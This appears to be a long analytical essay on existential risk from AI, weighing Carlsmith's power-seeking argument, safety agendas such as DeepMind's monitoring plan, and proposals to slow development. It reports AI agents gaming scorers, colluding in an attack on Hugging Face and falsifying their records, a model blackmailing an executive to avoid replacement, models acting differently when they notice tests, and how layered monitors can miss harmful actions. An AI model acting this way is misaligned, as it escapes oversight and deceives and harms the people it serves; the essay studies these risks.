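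Anyone who wants safety research now also has to believe that work done before AGI exists can help. Everitt and colleagues defend starting early on practical grounds, comparing it to a city requiring earthquake-safe buildings even if an earthquake is unlikely. They also find the control of more intelligent machines scientifically interesting, which might justify a few professorships but hardly a large budget. Ngo adds in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* that evidence about AGI is hard to get before somebody builds one, so people have to prepare under uncertainty. AGI is therefore harder to prepare for than earthquakes. Engineers have records of thousands of earthquakes and can shake a test building until it falls, whereas safety researchers have to rely on arguments and on weaker systems that may behave differently from AGI.

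### How an AI could acquire the wrong aims

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes two ways training can go wrong. The first is the problem seen in the customer-service agent that closed complaints without solving them, where a high score usually, but not always, means the AI did what the developers wanted. In one experiment, an AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated how well an AI grasped an object, and the AI learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Such faults are easy to fix in simple systems, but they get harder to find as AI gets better at inventing unexpected strategies and as its work becomes too complicated for the people rating it to follow.

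The other problem can occur even if the scoring is perfect. Suppose developers train an AI to find its way out of mazes, and every exit has a green arrow beside it. The AI might learn to look for exits or for green arrows, and both would earn the same score. Developers would see the difference only in a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Something similar happened in human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but they evolved desires for things like sex and status, which their descendants now often satisfy while using contraception.

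A sufficiently intelligent AI would probably understand what its designers meant, as critics of the argument often reply, but it could understand their aims without sharing them. Similarly, people who learn about evolution don't respond by trying to have as many children as possible. Everitt and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The thesis doesn't predict how often ordinary training would produce a highly intelligent system with a bad goal, which Carlsmith treats as an open empirical question. Developers can look for bad aims by searching for situations that reveal them or by trying to identify them from the numbers inside a model.

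### Why power is useful for many aims

An AI can have the wrong aim without threatening humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, supplies only town A when it should also supply town B. People in town B might suffer badly, but everyone else would be safe. The AI would be much more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or stopped engineers from correcting it. Carlsmith expects most aims to give a capable planner reasons to do such things, because an AI is more likely to achieve its aim if it stays switched on, keeps that aim, and acquires money and computing power. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

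In one simple example of AIs seeking control without being directly rewarded for it, OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The teams still learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps, since whoever controlled these usually won.

Most people don't try to seize power, which might suggest that intelligent planners needn't either. Carlsmith replies that getting power takes too much effort for most people. Few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People also have moral scruples about how they gain power, and it is unclear whether training would reliably give AI anything equivalent.

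Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. In a simple illustration of it, an agent in a hallway can open a door to a room with one prize or a door to a room with nine. If its preferences among the ten prizes are random, its favourite will be behind the second door nine times out of ten. So most possible agents prefer the door that gives them more options.

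David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines this theorem and a similar one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, and argues that they don't give Carlsmith's premises the support they need. The hallway example shows some of the gaps. Developers don't give AI random preferences, and an agent trained to want the single prize will go straight to it. Having more options is also very different from having power over people, as when someone takes an umbrella to work.

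*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. A simple example shows why that might be. Suppose an AI values the outcome at 10 if it cooperates with people, 20 if it seizes control, and 0 if it tries to seize control and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. If it values cooperation at 19 instead, the chance must be above 95%. An AI with modest aims therefore has much less reason to take the risk. This fits Ngo's point, quoted in *Commentary on AGI safety from first principles*, that the danger comes only from agents with goals large enough to benefit from such influence. The example also implies that a weak AI would cooperate whatever its aims were, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a much stronger one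 would behave.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith estimated the probability that the whole argument holds for the period up to 2070. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking. A system could meet this description without being AGI if it were bad at most other things.

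He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
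| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly everybody has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.4% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

Doubling any of these probabilities would double the total, but some have more room to rise than others. Certainty about the sixth premise would add almost nothing to the total, while certainty about both the third and the fifth would raise it to 32%. Giving those two only 10% each would lower it to 0.3%. Most disagreement about the estimate should therefore be about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe, and whether people could stop it after it had begun to do serious damage.

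Progress in AI since 2021 bears most directly on the first premise. Raising its probability to 95% and leaving the others unchanged gives a total of only 7.5%. But the other probabilities may depend on when these systems arrive. Carlsmith considered 50 years a long time to make progress on the problem described in the third premise, so someone who expects these systems by 2030 should probably give that premise more than 40%.

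In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note doesn't give new figures for the premises, but small changes to them could account for the increase. For example, raising the third and fifth from 40% to 57% doubles the total. He also warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

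### Whether the estimate is too low

Multiplying many probabilities can bias the result downward, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, but lowering each to 80% gives 26%. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate a later one. For example, if AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, its makers would probably be struggling to control it, and the next premise would look more likely than it does today.

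Carlsmith checked for this bias by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, but he was already used to thinking about the argument as six premises, so the check wasn't very independent. He also described the estimate as a lower bound, since disaster could come without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

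The estimate also leaves out whole categories of danger, such as people abusing an obedient AI, which Friederich feared. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warns that a narrow definition can give readers a false sense of security by moving some of the risk into a category that nobody has estimated.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects to Carlsmith's framing. Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe, but one could instead list what has to go right for people to reach lasting safety. Suppose they need safety methods that work, companies that all use them, governments that enforce this and security good enough to stop thieves. If each is 80% likely given the others, people get all four only 41% of the time. That doesn't make catastrophe 59% likely, because people could lack one of the four and still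 avoid it. But it does show how much an estimate can depend on whether the forecaster lists the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for safety.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In their view, developers grow AI instead of designing it, and its aims could differ from what they trained it for as oddly as a taste for artificial sweeteners differs from a need for calories. They also think a superintelligence would defeat people easily and nobody would get a second try. If people could build such systems and had strong reasons to, someone who assigned a 95% probability to each of Carlsmith's last four premises would put the chance of catastrophe at 81%.

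The main question is how much people can learn from weaker AI. Carlsmith expects smaller failures, or warning shots, to lead to better practices and regulation, as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that safety methods tested on AI too weak to take over may fail the first time they face one that is strong enough. They are right that nobody can safely rehearse that situation, but assigning a 95% chance of failure to every stage requires a lot of confidence about machines that don't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is also about superintelligence, so it applies less directly to AGI that stays near human level.

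### Whether the estimate is too high

Carlsmith himself gave some of the best reasons for a lower figure. Detailed stories about the future are usually wrong, often in ways that the people discussing them never considered. Most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He also thought that developers might make a lot of progress by training AI strongly against any power-seeking they could observe, and that the threat of lawsuits and regulation would make companies cautious.

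Thorstad's criticism applies mainly to the third and fourth premises. If power-seeking is merely possible for an AI with a wrong aim, both probabilities could be much lower than Carlsmith's. The lack of a theorem doesn't make these probabilities close to zero, though, since nobody has a theorem showing that trained agents won't seek power either. The disagreement is partly about who has to prove their case. Philosophers usually expect the person making a surprising claim to prove it, while safety engineers expect a manufacturer to show that its product is safe.

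In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026) thinks the argument is wrong about the source of the danger. In his view, the danger comes from general intelligence itself, so even a well-aligned AGI would inherit it. He compares horseshoe crabs, which have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, with *Homo sapiens*, which is about 300,000 years old and has already created threats to its own survival. This is weak evidence that intelligence shortens survival, because horseshoe crabs are a whole group of species, Klotz picked them because they lasted, and most lineages without general intelligence have died out. His more useful point is that alignment alone might not make AGI safe.

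### The attack on Hugging Face

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as claims that researchers can check against evidence. It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit faulty scoring, but no public example of an AI system seeking power because its aims were misaligned. Much more evidence is now available.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Errors in the test made some of their tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done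 this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

OpenAI released its own report on the same day. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) describes the incident as an escape from the company's control and notes that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

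In 2021 Carlsmith had listed possible forms of unintended power-seeking, including breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. The agents did all of these only to get a passing score. The attack is therefore good evidence that current training can produce agents that competently pursue something their developers didn't intend. But METR's main findings don't suggest that the agents sought lasting control over anything, and their activity declined after many of their runs ended. OpenAI had also asked them to hack one target, so it is less surprising that they hacked another than it would be for agents assigned to do accounting.

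A comment on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes a passage about one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. The roughly 500 others that used the board without joining the attack did not necessarily object to it. At the height of the attack, most of the agents then on the board were taking part.

The investigation had serious limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from what they published. They had so many long records to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They could describe what happened much better than they could explain why the models were inclined to do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full explanation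 would require, including permission to run the models, search their training data and ideally repeat the training without parts of that data.

### Models that notice tests, and training that seems to work

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. People scored 0.92.

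Tests of AI models are less informative if the models behave better when they notice they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. When Anthropic also told the model to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. The setup left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 55% isn't an estimate of how often AI would blackmail people at work. The two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways. But the gap is large enough to make good behaviour in an obvious test much less reassuring.

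Other results are more hopeful. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert action before it acted. Covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% across a set of tests. This supports Carlsmith's suggestion that developers could train away a lot of bad behaviour. However, o3 still sometimes failed seriously. It also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

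Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this evidence should change Carlsmith's estimate. He gave his third premise 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If results like these are twice as likely when the premise is true as when it is false, the odds become 4 to 3, or 57%, and his overall estimate rises from 5% to 7%. If they are five times as likely, it rises to almost 10%. The right ratio is debatable, because a new technology might well produce such incidents even if its makers were going to fix it. None of these models has met the stricter definitions of AGI, so the results are weak evidence about aims that an AI might hold for months or years.

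The attack on Hugging Face could also lower the risk by making people more careful. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot but says it might be the last. If companies and governments respond well, the fourth and fifth premises become less likely, though the third looks stronger.

### What changes if AGI is less likely soon

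Forecasters disagree about how soon AGI will come, so it helps to know which conclusions depend on the date. Suppose that if AGI arrives within ten years, there is an 8% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, which is about the product of the probabilities Carlsmith gives his last five premises. Suppose also that a $10 billion research programme would remove one hundredth of that risk. The world has about 8 billion people.

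| | 50% chance of AGI within ten years | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 4% | 0.8% |
| Reduction from the programme | 0.04 percentage points | 0.008 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved | 3.2 million | 640,000 |
| Cost per expected life saved | About $3,100 | About $15,600 |

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it evaluates safety measures. By that standard, the programme is an excellent investment whether the probability is 50% or 10%. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, and the programme does better than they do at 50% but worse at 10%. So even at 10% there is still a case for some safety research, though perhaps not for giving it the next available dollar.

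The result depends even more on whether the research works. If the programme removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, saving each life would cost about $310,000 at a 50% chance of AGI and $1.6 million at 10%. Governments might still fund it, but a donor who wanted to save as many lives as possible would choose malaria nets. The example leaves out future generations and the chance that today's research would also help with an AGI that came later, either of which would strengthen the case.

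The case for measures with serious downsides depends more on the forecast. Halting AI development for several years would delay new medicines and other benefits whether or not AGI was near. If the expected gain in safety only just outweighed these losses at a 50% chance of AGI, it would be worth only about a fifth as much as the losses at a 10% chance.

Ngo compares AGI to a message from space announcing that aliens will land within a century. Even people who doubted the message, or doubted that the aliens would be hostile, should want to prepare. But he rejects the claim that safety work should remain a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1%. If the chance is that low, he thinks, the arguments for worrying probably contain some basic confusion, which researchers should clear up before they try to make AI safer. The 0.8% in the table is close to that range.

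### Whether safety work does harm

Some critics object that worrying about AGI takes attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fraud. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in 2025, in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people. Reading headlines about AI destroying humanity made people more worried about that outcome but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured only opinions, and legislators and researchers have limited time and money, so work on AGI takeover can still displace work on present harms. The conflict is smallest for work that helps with both, such as detecting when an AI agent has falsified its records.

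Another objection is that work done too early may be useless. Everitt and colleagues' 2018 review partly supports this. It devotes considerable space to AIXI, Hutter's model of universal AI, and mentions theories of how to bet on the 50th digit of π before calculating it. Neither has had much visible influence on how companies train language models. But the review also covers AI that exploits its scoring, and the question of whether an AI would cooperate with people trying to correct it. Those two topics would have been reasonable preparation for the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Early work therefore has a mixed record, and has been better at identifying problems than at solving them.

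The most awkward objection is that safety research can speed up AI. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly so that it could learn goals too vague to write down. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In its 2022 tests, people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method helped make ChatGPT useful enough to set off a commercial race.

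That doesn't make the research a mistake, since companies might have found the method anyway, and models without it would follow instructions less well. But someone who funds safety work should account for the lost preparation time. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. A technique that lowers it by one point but brings AGI six months closer still reduces the chance by 0.75 points overall. If the technique brings AGI three years closer, it raises the chance overall.

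## Choosing safety work under uncertainty about AGI

The choice of which safety work to do depends on when and how a researcher expects AGI to arrive. Someone who expects it within five years has to work with the kind of model that companies are building now. If they instead expect it in 2060, from a design not yet invented, they could waste a career studying quirks of today's chatbots that the new design may not share.

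### If AGI comes soon, by current methods

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety. It covers AGI at the "virtuoso" level, which matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and is limited to harm serious enough to affect humanity as a whole. Developers can't wait for such harm to happen before they fix its causes, though they can with most products.

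The plan depends on five assumptions about how AGI will arrive:

| Assumption | Effect on the research |
|---|---|
| Developers keep using current methods | Study safety techniques that fit today's training |
| AI doesn't stop at human level | Don't rely on unaided people to judge its work |
| Dates are very uncertain, but 2030 is plausible | Prefer measures that developers could add at short notice |
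| AI may speed up AI research | Use AI in safety research too |
| Ability rises without large jumps | Test each generation, and leave superintelligence for later |

In the last assumption, Shah and colleagues expect no large jump in general ability unless computation or research effort also jumps, but they allow for very fast progress in calendar time. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months of 2026. One test can't refute an assumption about general ability, but a company that checked for a dangerous skill twice a year could have missed a rise that fast.

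The plan sorts risks into four kinds by their cause. In misuse, a user sets out to do harm, as when a hacker gets AI to help attack a power station. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm its developer didn't intend, for example by giving a persuasive answer it knows is false. Mistakes are harms the AI doesn't foresee, such as overloading a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs repair. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and they think structural risks need new norms and institutions that one company can't supply.

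One way to reduce the risk of misuse is to test whether a model has dangerous abilities, then restrict who can use it and protect it from theft. Testers would try to break these protections, and would be given advantages such as full knowledge of how the protections work, because a real attacker might spend far longer trying.

They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model to have the intended aims, which becomes hard once nobody can tell whether its work is good. "Amplified oversight" uses AI to help people judge that work. For example, two copies of a model might each try to expose flaws in the other's answer. A person who would never have found a subtle error in a bridge design would then only have to decide whether the copy pointing it out is right. Developers would train the model on these judgements and search for unusual situations in which it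 still behaves badly.

The second line of defence assumes that the first has failed. Developers would treat the AI like an employee they don't trust, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. A monitor that is cheap to run would check every action and pass suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor. If agents take a million actions a day and each monitor flags 1% of what it checks, the second monitor has 10,000 actions to examine and people have 100. But if each monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it checks, people never see 19% of all harmful actions.

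Monitors may also be AI models with aims of their own, so Shah and colleagues want safety arguments that hold even if models collude. The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents cooperated, makes that requirement look much less theoretical. Shah and colleagues also warn against training an AI on a monitor's verdicts, because the AI might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

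Only the first line of defence would let people hand later safety research to AI, because containing a model does not give it a reason to do its best when working on the next model's aims. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 should therefore prioritise amplified oversight over containment, even though containment is probably closer to being ready.

Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, quotes a critic of the plan, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who thinks AGI is too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". A Google spokesperson replied that the approach works with more than one definition. That reply is fair for most of the research, because people can test a monitor on any agent, whether or not it counts as AGI. Khlaaf's objection is stronger against the claim that AGI is plausible by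 2030.

Anthony Aguirre called the plan an admirable effort but said that "much more is needed" because people are far closer to building such systems than to understanding how to control them. Shah and colleagues partly agree, describing their plan as a research agenda with many unsolved problems and governance as at least as important.

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues postponed work on "goal drift", in which an AI's aims change as it learns new concepts during use, partly because models were so poor at the kind of learning that the ARC-AGI puzzles test. The case for postponing it is now weaker, because models have since solved most of those puzzles. But they still don't keep what they learn, so the danger may not have arrived.

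The plan could also fail if its first assumption is wrong. If current methods stall, much of the research becomes less relevant, but the danger also becomes less pressing. If a new method replaces them, the danger would remain, and Shah and colleagues accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate.

### If AGI comes from a brain-like design

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, works on one version of that second possibility. He thinks most of the human cortex runs a single general learning procedure, which builds a model of the world and plans with it. Older parts of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the innate drives that make people enjoy food, dislike pain and want company. An AGI with a similar design would have a powerful learner and a separate source of reward, and the goals it developed would depend heavily on that reward.

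Byrnes wants to work out which drives would make such an AGI kind, or at least docile, before anyone finishes building the learner. Part of this work is neuroscience. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that are central to aggression, and others that are central to nurturing young or to seeking company after isolation. Nobody can yet write a reward that produces kindness, but engineers might be able to if scientists understood how the equivalent human circuits do it.

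In 2024 Byrnes addressed this argument to Dileep George, a researcher in AI and neuroscience at DeepMind who hopes to discover how the cortex learns. They agree on a great deal, and both doubt that language models will lead to powerful AGI. George compares the companies that build these models to the makers of zeppelins, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. But George had said in an interview that people will notice problems and adapt as AI gradually develops. Byrnes thinks this confidence is misplaced, and that George's research would bring AGI closer without helping to give it good motives.

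Byrnes could not find George discussing an AGI's motives, so he answered the replies that other researchers give. Some expect good motives to appear on their own as long as nobody adds bad ones. Byrnes points out that if MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, got a reward of zero for everything, it would make random moves forever and never start helping its opponents. Others would build AGI without motives, but people want AGI to found companies and make discoveries, and Byrnes thinks a system will do that only if something makes it want to. Even a harmless-sounding drive can make power useful. An AGI that was only curious might seek power to make sure it never ran out of interesting things to do.

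He argues that people may not adapt, because noticing a problem often doesn't solve it. The Soviet Union ratified a treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly continued its enormous programme. An AGI with no concern for people could still earn its builder a lot of money, as slaves who hated their masters did, so the builder might keep running it after seeing the warning signs. Since the builder would take the profit and share the risk with everyone else, there is good reason not to rely on a builder's confidence, even when the builder is brilliant and means well.

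Byrnes's argument is strongest for people who already share his view of how AGI will work, and progress since 2024 has made that view harder to hold. Language models have done far more than George's comparison with zeppelins would suggest, but they still can't learn continually as brains do. Developers also now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so the question of which rewards produce which motives now applies to language models too.

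### If AGI is distant

Someone who expects AGI after 2050 has less reason to study any particular model. Shah and colleagues mention three kinds of research that take longer to pay off but could eventually make AI safer. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, reason about itself and accept correction. The science of deep learning is research into why training a neural network produces the abilities and tendencies it does. Formal methods are ways of proving that a program meets a written specification.

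Such work may keep its value because it doesn't depend on one product. For example, the developers of the proof checker Lean released it in 2013, and mathematicians began building its library, Mathlib, a few years later. Neither group could have known that people would use both to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. People also keep their value, since a researcher can change topics and an agency with experienced inspectors can inspect something new. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until 2032, which is too late for an AGI in 2030 but leaves 18 years to work before one in 2050.

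Researchers who start safety work early may prepare for the wrong thing, as some theorists in Everitt and colleagues' review seem to have done. Regulators can make the same mistake by setting rules before anyone knows what the technology looks like.

Suppose a project on today's models would lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 units if AGI comes within ten years and by 2 if it comes later. A theory project would lower it by 2 in the first case and 15 in the second. With p as the chance of AGI within ten years, the two are equally good when:

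20p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 15(1 − p)

This gives a break-even p of about 42%, above which the project on today's models is better than theory. But if AGI is distant, other people will have decades to do the same theory. If they would produce half of its benefit anyway, the 15 becomes 7.5 and the break-even point falls to about 23%. So a researcher who thinks AGI is probably distant can still have good reason to work on the near case, where fewer people have time to help.

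Those numbers are for one person choosing one project. A whole field can work on several projects at once, and it should, because the first ten people on a neglected problem usually achieve more than ten people added to a crowded one.

### If no method will be ready in time

All of this research depends on somebody finishing it before it is needed. People who doubt this will happen have proposed not building AGI, or building it more slowly.

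In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent AGI and encourage "Tool AI" instead. These tools could be extremely capable, as long as no system combined the three properties in his definition of AGI. For example, a program might design drugs better than any chemist without being able to run a company. He expects such tools to bring most of the benefits people hope for, especially in medicine and science. He thinks alignment research alone isn't enough, because even an obedient AGI would concentrate power and disrupt society too quickly.

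To enforce this, governments would first require companies to measure and report the computation they use. They would then cap it, both for training and for running models, partly through security features built into the chips. Only a few companies make these chips, so Aguirre thinks inspectors could check compliance. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be liable for harm even if they had been careful, while makers of safer systems would get some legal protection. The most dangerous systems would also need safety guarantees before anyone built them.

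A fixed cap on computation would weaken every year as algorithms improve. If better algorithms are worth a threefold increase in computation each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, after five years the permitted amount would achieve what takes 243 times as much today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap. A brain-like design that learned as efficiently as a person might also need so little computation that the cap would not affect it. Since autonomy is easy to add to a finished model, inspectors would have to watch how people use models as well as how they train them.

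In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI down without stopping it. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers now have something relevant to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

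The September essay called for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, then for democratic countries to coordinate, and finally for other governments to do so too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws to make companies slow down. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training or using advanced models, and a government could block a model that failed independent tests. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The most specific proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build its successors.

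An illustrative case shows how the wait would work. Suppose that building a new model takes 120 days, and that each model halves the time needed for the next. The time to build ten generations would be:

| Wait between generations | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 240 days |
| 14 days | 366 days |
| 60 days | 780 days |
| 90 days | 1,050 days |

The wait hardly matters while models take months to build, but it prevents a runaway in which each generation takes only days. These totals overstate the delay, because the previous model could keep working on the next one during the wait. The rule limits how often models improve each other, but not how much.

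Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for itself. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Many critics think the proposals do far too little. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in them would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so official approval might only make reckless development look respectable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes the essay but doubts Anthropic. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and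 limited the government's power to block models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that every country joined. The answer would show whether the dispute is about enforcement, which inspectors and treaties might improve, or about how dangerous AI is.

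### The case against slowing down

Governments have shown little enthusiasm for slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

The Chinese complaint has some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. He puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. An American slowdown longer than that would need either Chinese cooperation or restrictions that held China back, and the restrictions make cooperation less likely.

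Some people in the industry object for other reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also expects large companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow. Such rules could hurt his own company, but the worry is reasonable, and it applies even more to Aguirre's plan than to Amodei's. Voluntary restraint also does little if competitors carry on, and Google had released four leading models in about six weeks.

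The other serious drawback of slowing AI is that it would delay the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that slowing AI by a year postponed medical advances that would have saved 20 million of them. Setting future generations aside, in a world of 8 billion people the slowdown would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.25 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost. At Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, the extra year would have to remove a twentieth of the risk, which seems achievable. If the whole risk were 0.2%, even a slowdown that removed all of it would lead to more deaths than it prevented. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because doctors and scientists could keep using the models they already had.

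### Three readers and what they should support

The readers in this table are imaginary. Their expectations about the near-peer stage matter because writing laws and testing them in court takes years.

| | Software engineer | Neuroscientist | Law lecturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AGI | By 2030 | Around 2040 | After 2060 |
| Expected design | Today's models with more training | A brain-like learner | Unknown |
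| Near-peer stage | Under a year | A few years | Decades |
| Work to favour | Amplified oversight, monitoring and a speed limit on self-improvement | Drives that would make an AGI care about people, before details of the learner | Theory, training researchers, and courts that can handle AI |
| A reason to reconsider | Models stop improving despite much more computation | A language model learns a job over months as well as a person | AI takes over AI research by 2028 |

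A law of contracts between people and AI is of little use to the engineer, because the near-peer stage might end before a court heard the first case. For the lecturer, developing that law could be the most useful work. The neuroscientist should be wary of improving the learner before anyone understands the drives, even though improving it would be the quickest way to a famous result.

All three can support independent investigation of incidents. METR's short investigation of the attack on Hugging Face did not determine why the agents were inclined to behave as they did, and a longer one might. The engineer could use the answer immediately, the neuroscientist would learn how rewards produce unwanted motives, and the lecturer would have evidence for deciding who should pay for the damage.

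They can also agree on records that an AI can't falsify and on better security against theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards from a model of any design. Teaching more people to do safety research helps the neuroscientist and the lecturer most, but it can also help the engineer if the courses take only months and the students are already good programmers.

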